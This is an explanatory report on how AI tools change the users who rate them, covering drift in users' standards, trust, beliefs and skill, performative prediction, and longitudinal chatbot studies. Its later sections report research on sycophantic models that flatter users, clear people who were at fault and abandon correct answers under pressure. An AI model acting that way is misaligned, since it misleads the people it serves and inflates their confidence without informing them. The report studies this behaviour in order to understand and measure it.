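# Measuring AI tools by their users' judgments when the tools change those users

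## How an AI tool changes the people who score it

Many developers score their AI tools with user-based metrics, which are computed from what users report, believe or choose. They ask whether an answer helped, how much users trust the tool, whether users feel better informed, or which of two answers they prefer. These metrics are easy to collect, and some questions can't be answered without them, since only users know whether they are satisfied. But an AI tool can change its users. Someone who has relied on it for six months may expect more or less of it, hold beliefs picked up from it, and have lost the habit of doing the task alone. Their ratings in March and September may therefore differ even if the tool has stayed the same.

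Suppose an assistant helps people check claims. A user pastes in a headline or a rumour, and the assistant searches the web and returns a verdict with sources. Once a month the developer asks every active user how satisfied they are with the assistant, from 0 to 100, and how confident they are in what they now believe about the claims they checked. Average satisfaction is 70 in March and 75 in September, and the developer would like to conclude that the assistant has improved.

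A rise in an assistant's average rating may mean that the assistant has improved, but it can also result from changes in who uses it or how they use it. Suppose that 900 people used the assistant in March, and 600 rated it 80 while 300 rated it 50, for an average of 70. By September, 180 of the users who rated it 50 have left. The assistant and everyone else's ratings are unchanged, yet the average over the remaining 720 people is 75. The average could also rise because users learned to phrase claims so that the assistant finds the right sources, or because they stopped opening the sources and so stopped noticing the bad ones. If the assistant improves while its users grow more demanding, the average may stay at 70 for a year.

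### Five ways users change between two scores

Users' standards, trust in the tool, beliefs about the subject and skill without the tool can all change between one score and the next. So can the group of people still using the tool. A standard here means a user's own sense of what counts as a good answer or a high rating.

| What changes | The score rises when, for example | The score falls when, for example |
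|---|---|---|
| Standards | months of two-line verdicts teach a user to expect no more than two lines | a user tries a rival that links every source, and the old verdicts now look thin |
| Trust in the tool | a run of plausible verdicts leads a user to assume that the next one is right | the assistant declares one hoax true, and the user doubts it from then on |
| Beliefs about the subject | a user adopts the assistant's view of a topic, and its later verdicts agree with what the user already thinks | the assistant shows that experts disagree, and the user becomes less confident |
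| Skill without the tool | a user forgets how to check a source alone, needs the assistant more and misses its mistakes | a user becomes good at checking, spots mistakes and needs the assistant less |
| Who is still using it | dissatisfied users leave | satisfied users leave because they have learned what they came for |

Each of the five causes can raise or lower a score, so the developer cannot identify the cause from the direction of the change. Some directions are more likely than others, though. People who dislike a tool have more reason to quit than people who like it, so departures will mostly raise a score. Contact with better products raises users' standards and so lowers the score. The effect of a change in skill depends largely on how the developer defines success. If "benefit" means the gap between users' results with the assistant and their results without it, a loss of unaided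 skill widens the gap and makes the assistant look more valuable, even though nobody checks claims any better.

Large-scale evidence that users' standards rise comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share also rose within individual voters, whom the study could identify only imperfectly, by network address.

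Users' standards can also relax. In *PAIR* (2026), a two-week study of a conversational agent that infers users' emotions, one participant grew more accepting of responses that had become familiar. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), frequent ChatGPT users were more likely than infrequent users to say that a system's answers met or exceeded their expectations. Their standards may have relaxed with use, but it may also be that people whom ChatGPT disappoints never become frequent users.

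Trust in a tool tends to grow with exposure, meaning how much and for how long someone has used it before judging it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues found that over five daily sessions of relationship advice, people rated a chatbot as steadily more competent and useful, even when it kept no memory of them.

Changes in users' beliefs and skill are easiest to see in studies of claim checking. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge news items as real or fake over four weeks. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. When their first judgment was wrong, they changed it in 81% of the conversations, and their accuracy was about 21 points higher with the chatbot than before it. Their accuracy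 on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. This drop may not reflect lost skill, because accuracy at the start of each session fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance, and fatigue or a short-lived habit of relying on the chatbot would produce the same pattern. Every participant used the chatbot, so the study cannot show how people without it would have fared.

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) did have a comparison group, and it tested a system close to the assistant in the example. Right after using the system, people judged about 84% of claims correctly, against 59% for people who had read unrelated news. Ten days later, judging new claims without the system, both groups scored around 60%, so the users had neither gained nor lost relative to the others. Together, the two studies give better reason to expect that users won't develop skill than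 that they will lose it.

The pool of people rating a tool can shrink within days. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), physicians rated an AI clinical assistant daily for five days. 27 of them filled in the diary on the first day, 20 on the second, and only 10 on all five. Those ten physicians' ratings showed no significant trend, so drift is not inevitable, though a good deal of it could go undetected in so small a group.

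### Performative effects

A performative effect is a change in the thing measured, caused by deploying the system being scored. Predictions are the clearest examples. A prediction can be self-fulfilling, as when a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and the bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely. It can also be self-defeating, as when a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to that road and fill it up.

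Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would set off activity that changed the outcome. He concluded that theory and statistics alone could never make such forecasts work. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the same feedback loop in everyday life in 1948, naming it the self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a bank run, in which depositors who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail.

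In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and in parallel Herbert Simon, partly answered Morgenstern. They showed that a forecast can in principle allow for the reaction it will cause and so come true after publication, as long as the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. Machine learning researchers took up the question only in 2020, with *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (revised in 2021). The field's standard theory had assumed that the data stay the same whichever model is deployed. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. Their examples include recommendations, which shape the preferences they are supposed to match.

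Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between a system that does well by *learning*, which means fitting people as they are, and one that does well by *steering*, which means moving people to where they are easier to predict. The distinction applies directly to user ratings. The claim-checking assistant can reach 75 because it suits its users better or because its users have become easier to suit, which can happen without anyone intending it.

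People's judgments about their own minds add a complication, because the tool may have influenced those judgments. In the essay *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, Kim imagines a system that infers anxiety from someone's language and adjusts its questions and advice accordingly. If the person later reports being anxious, the system may have detected the anxiety or taught them to describe themselves that way, and the agreement doesn't show which happened. A correct warning can also be scored as an error. If the system predicts that someone will withdraw from company and helps them in time, the withdrawal never happens and the prediction looks wrong. Kim offers an argument but no data. Still, the same problem applies to the developer's question about confidence, because a user who has accepted the assistant's verdict will report confidence in it whether or not it was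 right.

Some changes in users are not performative effects of the tool under test. The models on Chatbot Arena were frozen, and Chen and colleagues attribute the harsher votes to progress across the whole field. Similarly, a rival's new release could lower the claim-checking assistant's satisfaction score, just as the assistant's own effects on people could.

### Wrong metrics, gamed metrics and changed judges

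A satisfaction score can also mislead while users stay exactly as they were, and the remedies differ.

Users' ratings of an AI tool may be wrong before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six language models to work with. Each person first saw a landing page that described the model accurately, or as stronger or weaker than it was. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. The grades another language model gave the finished work depended on which model people had used, not on how it had been described. How much people's impressions changed during the session had no detectable relation to those grades, but was related to whether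 the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt.

Users can even give lower scores to what better serves the developer's goal. In the study by Churina and colleagues, people who had practised by searching on their own did best ten days later, judging 77% of new claims correctly. They rated that session 3.5 out of 5, while every other batch of sessions averaged at least 4.4. The self-searchers joined in a later recruitment round and more than half of them dropped out, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Even so, their low rating is a problem for anyone who treats satisfaction as a sign of learning. In cases like these, the developer needs a different measure.

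Gaming a metric is different from changing the people who score. A gamed score may track quality fairly well until the system or its developer finds a feature that raises the score without changing quality. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. The same stored text scored 15.9 points lower with voters when it appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually (counting a tie as half a win). Voters explained their choices by the substance of the text, calling it incomplete, superficial or incorrect. A developer can therefore get better ratings for identical words by slowing down the display, even though the voters' standards, beliefs and skills have not changed. Showing every answer at the same pace removes the advantage.

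Neither remedy helps when the assistant changes the users who score it. Suppose the developer's questionnaire is perfect on day one: each question is clear, no trick of presentation affects the answers, and a 70 reliably marks a certain quality of verdict. The developer has established this relation between quality and answers only for those users in that month. Six months later, a user who used to open two sources per verdict opens none, has adopted the assistant's views on the topics they check, and answers 75. The answer is honest and the wording is still clear, but the score no longer marks the same quality of verdict because the user now translates quality into a number differently. Psychologists call such a change in the meaning of a self-report a response shift, and rewriting the question cannot undo it.

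A rough way to test whether use has changed the judges is to give the same saved verdicts to long-standing users and to fresh raters, who have not used the tool before. A metric that was wrong from the start, or a trick of presentation, will produce misleading scores from both groups. If use has changed the judges, the two groups should disagree, although they may also disagree because different kinds of people stay with a tool.

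### When the change is learning

The September score may still be more accurate than the March score, even if the tool changed the user who gave it. A user who has learned what good sourcing looks like may mark a verdict down from 80 to 65, and the 65 is the better-informed judgment. Chen and colleagues likewise say of their voters that if people's needs have really risen, a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that. Kim writes that a changed person "is not invalid evidence", and asks evaluators to include the system's influence in the evaluation.

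People also learn to use the tool, and their higher scores then reflect a real gain that came from them rather than the developer. In *PAIR*, average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while users wrote less per turn. Nine participants described adapting how they talked to the agent. One began conversations with as few words as possible, and another learned to state emotions outright. Shorter messages were not always a sign of skill, since one participant shared less after the agent had repeated its advice. Another could not tell whether the system had improved or she had become better at using it, so adding a question to a monthly survey is unlikely to tell the developer either.

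## How user ratings drift while the tool stays the same

Visitors to Chatbot Arena could also try every new product on the market, so their votes can't show how much a single tool changes the people who rate it. Controlled experiments measure this better by having each participant use the same unchanged chatbot repeatedly and answer the same questions more than once. Any steady change in the answers comes from the participants or their circumstances. Four large experiments of this kind appeared in 2025 and 2026, with paid participants and conversations mostly about personal matters. Answers changed in all four, but not in the same direction.

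### Competence and usefulness rise within a week

In the five-day study of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 992 participants talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions. One kept no memory from one day to the next, another received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the third received a profile drawn from a survey the person had filled in beforehand. The version without memory is the clearest test of drift, because people used the same system on the fifth day as on the first.

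Perceived competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per session, at about the same rate for all three versions. The two questions used different scales, so standardised effects are easier to compare. Cohen's d, which expresses a change in standard deviations, was 0.15 per session for competence and 0.12 for usefulness. Over the four steps from the first session to the fifth, the totals are roughly 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. These are larger than many studies would report for the same change, because Akbulut and colleagues divided by the variation left within each person's ratings rather than by the wider spread between people.

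Ratings of how appropriately the chatbot behaved stayed flat, with an estimated change of -0.001 points per session, so participants weren't simply becoming more generous on every question. Their standards may still have changed. Over the same five days, they became more willing to accept that people have friendships with AI (by 0.47 points) and share intimate information with it (by 0.74 points). Someone whose idea of acceptable behaviour has widened could give the same appropriateness rating using a different standard.

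The study doesn't show why ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose. Participants may have learned to use the chatbot better, come to trust it more or come to expect less of it. Ratings of the fifth-day conversations by new people could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't collect any. The topic also changed daily, from the foundations of a good relationship to showing appreciation and setting boundaries. If everyone met the topics in the same order, the topics may account for some of the rise.

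People dropping out can't have raised the average rating directly, because the analysis covers the same people in every session. But about 10% of those who finished the first session did not finish all five. If they were less satisfied, ratings rose less among everyone who started than among those who finished.

The difference between versions also shrank with repeated use. After the first session, people using the survey-based version scored 0.39 points lower on readiness to act on the day's advice, on a seven-point scale, than people using the version without memory. The gap then narrowed by about 0.05 points per session, so a one-day test would have shown about twice the gap that remained on day five. The evidence for this narrowing is weak (p = 0.046, uncorrected for multiple tests), but a longer experiment found a similar convergence with stronger evidence.

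### Habituation and the first session

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom who were asked to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how warm each person's chatbot was by using a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to or subtracted from the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-70B while it produced its replies. Adding the vector made the chatbot what they call relationship-seeking, so it used humour, claimed to have feelings and lived experience, and expressed interest in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot relationship-avoiding, or formal and impersonal.

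Steering kept the tool constant, which a written instruction would not have done. In a preliminary test, simulated users asked models partway through a conversation to act more like a friend or more like a tool. Relationship-seeking scores moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale for strongly steered models, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for models given their manner by a prompt. Participants therefore had little chance of changing the chatbot's manner through conversation during the month.

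After every conversation, people rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking chatbots scored 11 points higher on engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. It narrowed because ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the others rose by 0.19.

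The fall is an example of habituation, in which a response weakens as its cause recurs. A joke or a show of concern is striking the first time, but less so when something similar arrives every weekday. The plain chatbots lacked this novelty from the start, and people seem to have warmed to them. Both groups answered the same questions over the same weeks, so boredom with the questionnaire or growing practice with chatbots cannot easily explain why one set of ratings fell while the other rose. Careless answering could explain part of the convergence, since people who stop paying attention to the replies may settle on similar middling ratings. Dropout is a smaller concern here, because 91% of those who had at least one conversation were still taking part at the last one.

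First-session ratings thus overstate how much people will approve of a warm chatbot later. The relationship-seeking chatbots' lead averaged 7.4 points over the month. In the first session it was about one and a half times that, and nearly three times the lead that remained at the end. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on preferences from brief, isolated conversations like these. The first session would still have shown which chatbots people rated higher, because the relationship-seeking ones stayed ahead.

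In another comparison, the type of conversation that users rated higher probably changed during the month. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics, and the other half to debate UK policy. Emotional conversations began 2.6 points ahead on engagingness, but their lead shrank by 0.22 points per session. If it shrank steadily, it was gone by about the thirteenth session, and emotional conversations finished about 1.6 points behind. A developer who averaged ratings over the whole month would have found almost no difference (0.55 points) and missed the reversal.

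Engagingness and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, with the vector at half its strongest dose, and the strongest dose put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model scored at a little over a quarter of the strongest dose. Habituation to warmth is therefore relevant to ordinary assistants as well as to products sold as companions, though the experiment used a much smaller model than the leading commercial ones.

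The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots received almost the same helpfulness ratings, and the difference between them stayed stable all month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to the chatbot's charm while judging its practical value consistently. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because neither kind of chatbot had an advantage in helpfulness that could have faded. Helpfulness ratings did differ between emotional and political conversations, and that difference changed over time, with emotional conversations losing 0.28 points per session relative to political ones.

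### Liking a tool less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the urge to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone may keep opening a social media feed that no longer amuses them. Ratings of how engaging a chatbot is measure liking. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking people each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, a feeling they call separation distress.

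Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points per week on a 100-point scale. It rose faster with the warmer chatbots, which participants were rating as less engaging over time. Most of the rise came in the final week. Participants were still rating their distress about the end of that week's conversations, but this time they were about to lose the chatbot for good. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the end of the study rather than an attachment that had been growing all month.

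People's behaviour also suggested attachment. When the study ended, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of 1,506 other people who had used a chatbot only once. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. They did randomly assign the chatbot's warmth, so there is firmer evidence that it affected people's interest in AI companionship. After a month, people who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot were 5.8 points out of 100 more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a relationship-avoiding one.

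Kirk and colleagues also tracked how much each participant liked and wanted the chatbot. Both measures increased in 45% of people and decreased in 18%. In another 14%, liking grew but wanting did not. The remaining 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of dependency. A developer who counted return visits could mistake this last group for increasingly loyal customers, when asking them about enjoyment would show that they were less and less satisfied.

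Nearly the same rating can even fall in one study and rise in another. Among Kirk and colleagues' participants, the sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points per week, and it fell faster with warmer chatbots. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that a similar rating rose. Their three-week study of 1,364 people examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Some participants used no AI, and the rest had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one raised counterarguments. None of the versions remembered earlier conversations.

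People in the sycophantic and neutral groups felt slightly more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, with a steeper rise in the sycophantic group. No other post-conversation rating rose, and people's mood and certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly. These results may differ from those of Kirk and colleagues because half of the participants in the earlier study debated government policy, which gives a chatbot little chance to understand anyone personally. The studies also used different models, which may contribute.

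The longer experiments also cast doubt on how long the rise that Akbulut and colleagues found would last. Usefulness ratings went up over five days in their study, but helpfulness ratings did not go up over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Ratings may rise while people are finding out what a chatbot can do and then level off, but this is a guess, because the studies used different chatbots, questions and topics.

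### Ratings from people who chose the tool

Most people who answer a developer's survey chose to use the tool, and they may rate it more highly than others would. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with emotional support. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned most participants a partner at random, told them which kind they had, and had them exchange messages for five minutes. The main analysis covers 944 people, about 65% of whom had preferred the AI.

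People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked with a human did. People who had wanted a human but got the AI rated it higher only on satisfaction. Yet when a language model scored the transcripts, the AI's replies were equally empathic in both groups, so similar replies got different ratings depending on who received them. Because researchers can't assign preferences, the experiment can't show whether getting one's choice raises ratings or whether people who choose AI already think better of it.

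Either way, the developer faces the same practical problem. If a news app adds the claim-checking assistant as a default feature, many of the assistant's new users will never have asked for it, and average satisfaction could fall for that reason alone. The developer's earlier ratings came from people who had sought the assistant out, so they were a poor guide to what everyone else would think of it.

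People who are unwilling to use an AI can also become willing after trying it. After talking with the AI for five minutes, participants rated its capacity for emotional support 1.07 points higher than before (d = 0.91). Those who had originally wanted a human ended with ratings about as high as the initial ratings of those who had chosen the AI.

After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human. Most of this difference arose because people who talked with a human became more willing to do so again, although Shi and colleagues take it to mean that exposure to AI makes people more likely to choose it again. Based on the group sizes they report, the share choosing AI rose by only about two points in the AI group, from about 68%, while in the human group it fell from about 62% to 45.5%.

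A longer study by Shi and colleagues, run with OpenAI, offers better evidence that using AI shifts preferences towards it. The researchers asked participants to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics, but barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics, going from 20.2% to 19.0%. Both groups used ChatGPT daily and answered the same surveys, so general familiarity with the product and repeated questioning don't explain the difference.

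Even this sample consisted largely of willing users. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analyzed only the 981 who kept up the conversations and completed the surveys. They excluded 644 people for missing daily tasks, so the shift among everyone who enrolled may have been smaller. Participants also reported only whom they would choose, and the researchers did not track whom they turned to in daily life.

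When dissatisfied users leave an ordinary product, its score rises, and this growing willingness can raise it further. Active users can therefore give a tool a high and rising score while people who tried it once or had it imposed on them think poorly of it.

People rating an unfamiliar tool may judge it by the tools they already know. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked with a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their perceptions of the two began to converge.

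### The human alternative changes too

Some user-based metrics compare a tool with its alternatives, for example by asking whether a chatbot's advice is better than a friend's. Such a score can rise because users have become less satisfied with the friend's advice. Suppose users rate both the claim-checking assistant and a knowledgeable friend at 70. If using the assistant for a few months leads them to lower the friend's rating to 65, the assistant leads by 5 points without having improved.

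Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of such a change. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They did not spend detectably less time with others. The question covered social life in general, not advice in particular, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so the result is only suggestive evidence about how people would rate a friend's advice.

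The sycophantic chatbot seems to have lowered social satisfaction because it compared more favorably with other people. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group that gap was only 0.13 points, although people there did not feel significantly less understood by other people. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction, but this analysis is correlational and can't establish that the gap caused the dissatisfaction. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot turned people against those they had described to it, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase in blame after one conversation in a separate study of 1,099 people.

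It is also unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered social satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because both groups in the comparison used AI. The people who used no AI filled in only the first and last surveys, so there are no weekly results from them to compare with the others. The researchers had also chosen dilemmas in which the user was considering or had done something unwise. Affirmation and neutrality differ most in such cases, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

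A single conversation changed what people expected from others. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. The sycophantic group expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). In the three-week study, people's preference for asking someone close to them over asking the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted.

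Sycophancy may not be necessary for such a shift. Akbulut and colleagues report that after five days of advice from an ordinary chatbot, with or without memory, people felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. With the survey-based version, comfort with asking friends and experts did not decline. The study also found that people ended up more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking any human, but this is weaker evidence of drift because the first survey was about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while the last was about the particular chatbot they had been using.

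### Why one correction factor can't serve

It would be convenient to measure drift once and subtract it from every later score. The results so far show why that fails.

| Measure | Direction | Size | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (Akbulut and colleagues) | up | 0.14 points per session | learning to use the chatbot, more trust or lower standards |
| Usefulness (Akbulut and colleagues) | up | 0.14 points per session, on a different scale | the same candidates |
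| Appropriateness (Akbulut and colleagues) | flat | -0.001 points per session | no drift, or changes that cancel out |
| Engagingness of relationship-seeking chatbots (Kirk and colleagues) | down | 0.17 points out of 100 per session | habituation |
| Engagingness of relationship-avoiding chatbots (Kirk and colleagues) | up | 0.19 points out of 100 per session | growing used to a plain manner |
| Separation distress (Kirk and colleagues) | up | 1.92 points out of 100 per week | attachment and the approaching end of the study |
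| Feeling understood by the chatbot (Kirk and colleagues) | down | 1.70 points out of 100 per week | fading novelty |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot (Ibrahim and colleagues) | up | small, steeper with sycophancy | repeated affirmation, in part |
| Choosing AI for personal issues (Shi and colleagues) | up | from 25.4% to 31.9% in 28 days | conversations on personal topics |
| Satisfaction with social life (Ibrahim and colleagues) | lower with the sycophantic chatbot | 0.19 points out of 7, compared with the neutral one | a chatbot that feels nearly as understanding as people do |

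The same users' answers to different questions can drift in opposite directions. Among users of Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking chatbots, separation distress rose while ratings of engagingness fell. If the same correction were applied to both, returning one to its starting level would push the other further from its own. An average of the two could stay level while both changed.

Even for one question, the same correction can't be applied to every rating if the developer wants to compare two versions. To undo the drift in engagingness by the twentieth session, Kirk and colleagues would have to add about 3.2 points to the relationship-seeking chatbots' ratings and subtract about 3.6 from the relationship-avoiding ones'. Adding the same number to both would leave the difference between them at 4 points instead of restoring it to 11.

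A developer also can't safely correct for drift using another study's estimate. The sense of being understood fell in one experiment and rose in another, and the preference for AI shifted for personal topics but not for non-personal ones. The developer would have to estimate the drift for each question and each version of the tool, among people whose exposure is known and on the topics they actually bring. Even then, subtracting the drift would restore people's first-session judgment, which may be less informed than their later one.

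## Metrics built from users' beliefs, confidence and skill

A developer who doubts satisfaction ratings may instead measure how sure users are of what they now believe, whether they agree with the assistant's verdicts, how much time they think it saves them, and how much better they do with it than alone. These measures can also be inflated, though they look more resistant because charm alone can't make users better informed. A tool can make users surer without informing them, and it can increase its measured advantage by making them worse at working alone.

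### Sycophancy, approval and certainty

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that sided with either the writer or the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

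In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model's competence 6 to 8% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and one point in the real ones, and they were less willing to apologise or make amends.

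The live experiment compared the sycophantic chatbot with one told to treat the user's conduct as "morally unacceptable". It had no group that talked with a balanced chatbot or with no chatbot at all. Some of the one-point gap may therefore come from condemned users doubting themselves, and some of the 9% from their dislike of being condemned. Ordinary assistants seem closer to the sycophantic version, though. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 forum posts whose writers the community had found at fault, and on average the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, extended the work to three experiments with 2,405 people.

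Asking users whether the assistant is fair wouldn't have exposed the problem. Participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often with that version as with the other.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: a default assistant with no special instructions, an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, and a soft and a hard sycophant that supported the user's views to different degrees. They first asked each persona factual questions and had a simulated user push repeatedly for a different answer. The objective persona still had the right answer at the end on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the default, 44.7% for the soft sycophant and 8.7% for the hard one. On general-knowledge questions without pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%.

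Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the personas. They found the objective persona the least satisfying, at 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for the default. They also rated it lowest on respect and trusted it less than the default. A developer choosing by satisfaction would have dropped the persona that best withstood pressure. The accuracy test and the ratings came from different tasks, so the results don't show that people preferred wrong answers. The instructions also didn't separate disagreement from tone, so people may have objected to how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

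Measures of the users themselves differed much less between personas. People changed their opinion rating in 36% to 39% of discussions, depending on the persona. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between personas. A developer who asked only whether people felt surer afterwards would have recorded a gain for every persona, including the one that gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. The gain may not be due to AI, since no group thought about the topics without a chatbot.

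Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the default. The evidence for an overall difference between personas is borderline (p = 0.056 after correction for multiple outcomes). If the difference is real, a confidence metric would score the objective persona lower, even though people ought to be less sure after hearing a good objection.

In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the personas and revised their drafts. A language model graded the emails without being told which persona had given the feedback. Average quality rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. The final emails did not differ detectably in quality between personas, although users of the objective persona added about 15 words per email, compared with seven to nine for the others. Both emails were fairly easy to write, one a complaint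 about the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours, and a harder task might have revealed differences between the personas.

### How agreement produces certainty without accuracy

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that even a perfectly rational user, with no vanity to flatter, would grow surer of a belief after a sycophantic assistant confirms it. In this account, the assistant can have this effect without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit what the user already thinks while the user takes them for a fair sample.

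Suppose 100 users of the claim-checking assistant have seen the same ambiguous evidence about a rumour. The rumour is false, but each user thinks it 60% likely to be true. Sixty tell the assistant they believe it, and forty say they don't. The assistant then finds each user one item as if that user were right, so the item has an 80% chance of supporting what the user said. Users don't know that their statement influenced the choice, and they assume that items supporting a rumour turn up 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false.

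An item in favour raises a user's belief in the rumour from 60% to 86%, and an item against lowers it to 27%. Fifty-six users get an item in favour and forty-four get one against. Average belief in the rumour is still exactly 60%, so the group is no nearer the truth. But the probability users give to the answer they now think more likely has risen from 60% to an average of 80%.

An honest assistant would ignore what users said and return an item against the false rumour 80% of the time. Average belief in the rumour would drop to 39%, but average confidence would rise only to 75%. The sycophantic assistant would therefore score higher on the developer's monthly question about confidence. If the rumour had been true, honest evidence would have raised confidence to 83%, and the honest assistant would have scored higher. In this example, the confidence score ranks the wrong assistant first exactly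 when users initially lean towards the wrong answer.

The average stays put whatever the numbers. Write $p(h)$ for the probability a user gives to hypothesis $h$ before asking, and $d$ for the item the assistant supplies. Batista and Griffiths assume that people state a hypothesis $h^*$ as often as they believe it. Average belief in $h$ after one exchange is then

$$\sum_{d}\frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'}p(d\mid h')\,p(h')}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*)\;=\;\sum_d p(d\mid h)\,p(h)\;=\;p(h)$$

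The fraction is the user's belief after seeing $d$, by Bayes' rule. The sum to its right is how often the sycophantic assistant supplies $d$. That sum equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel and leave the user's initial belief. A user who keeps asking about the same hypothesis keeps receiving items drawn as if it were true, and so drifts towards certainty.

To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another set of three numbers.

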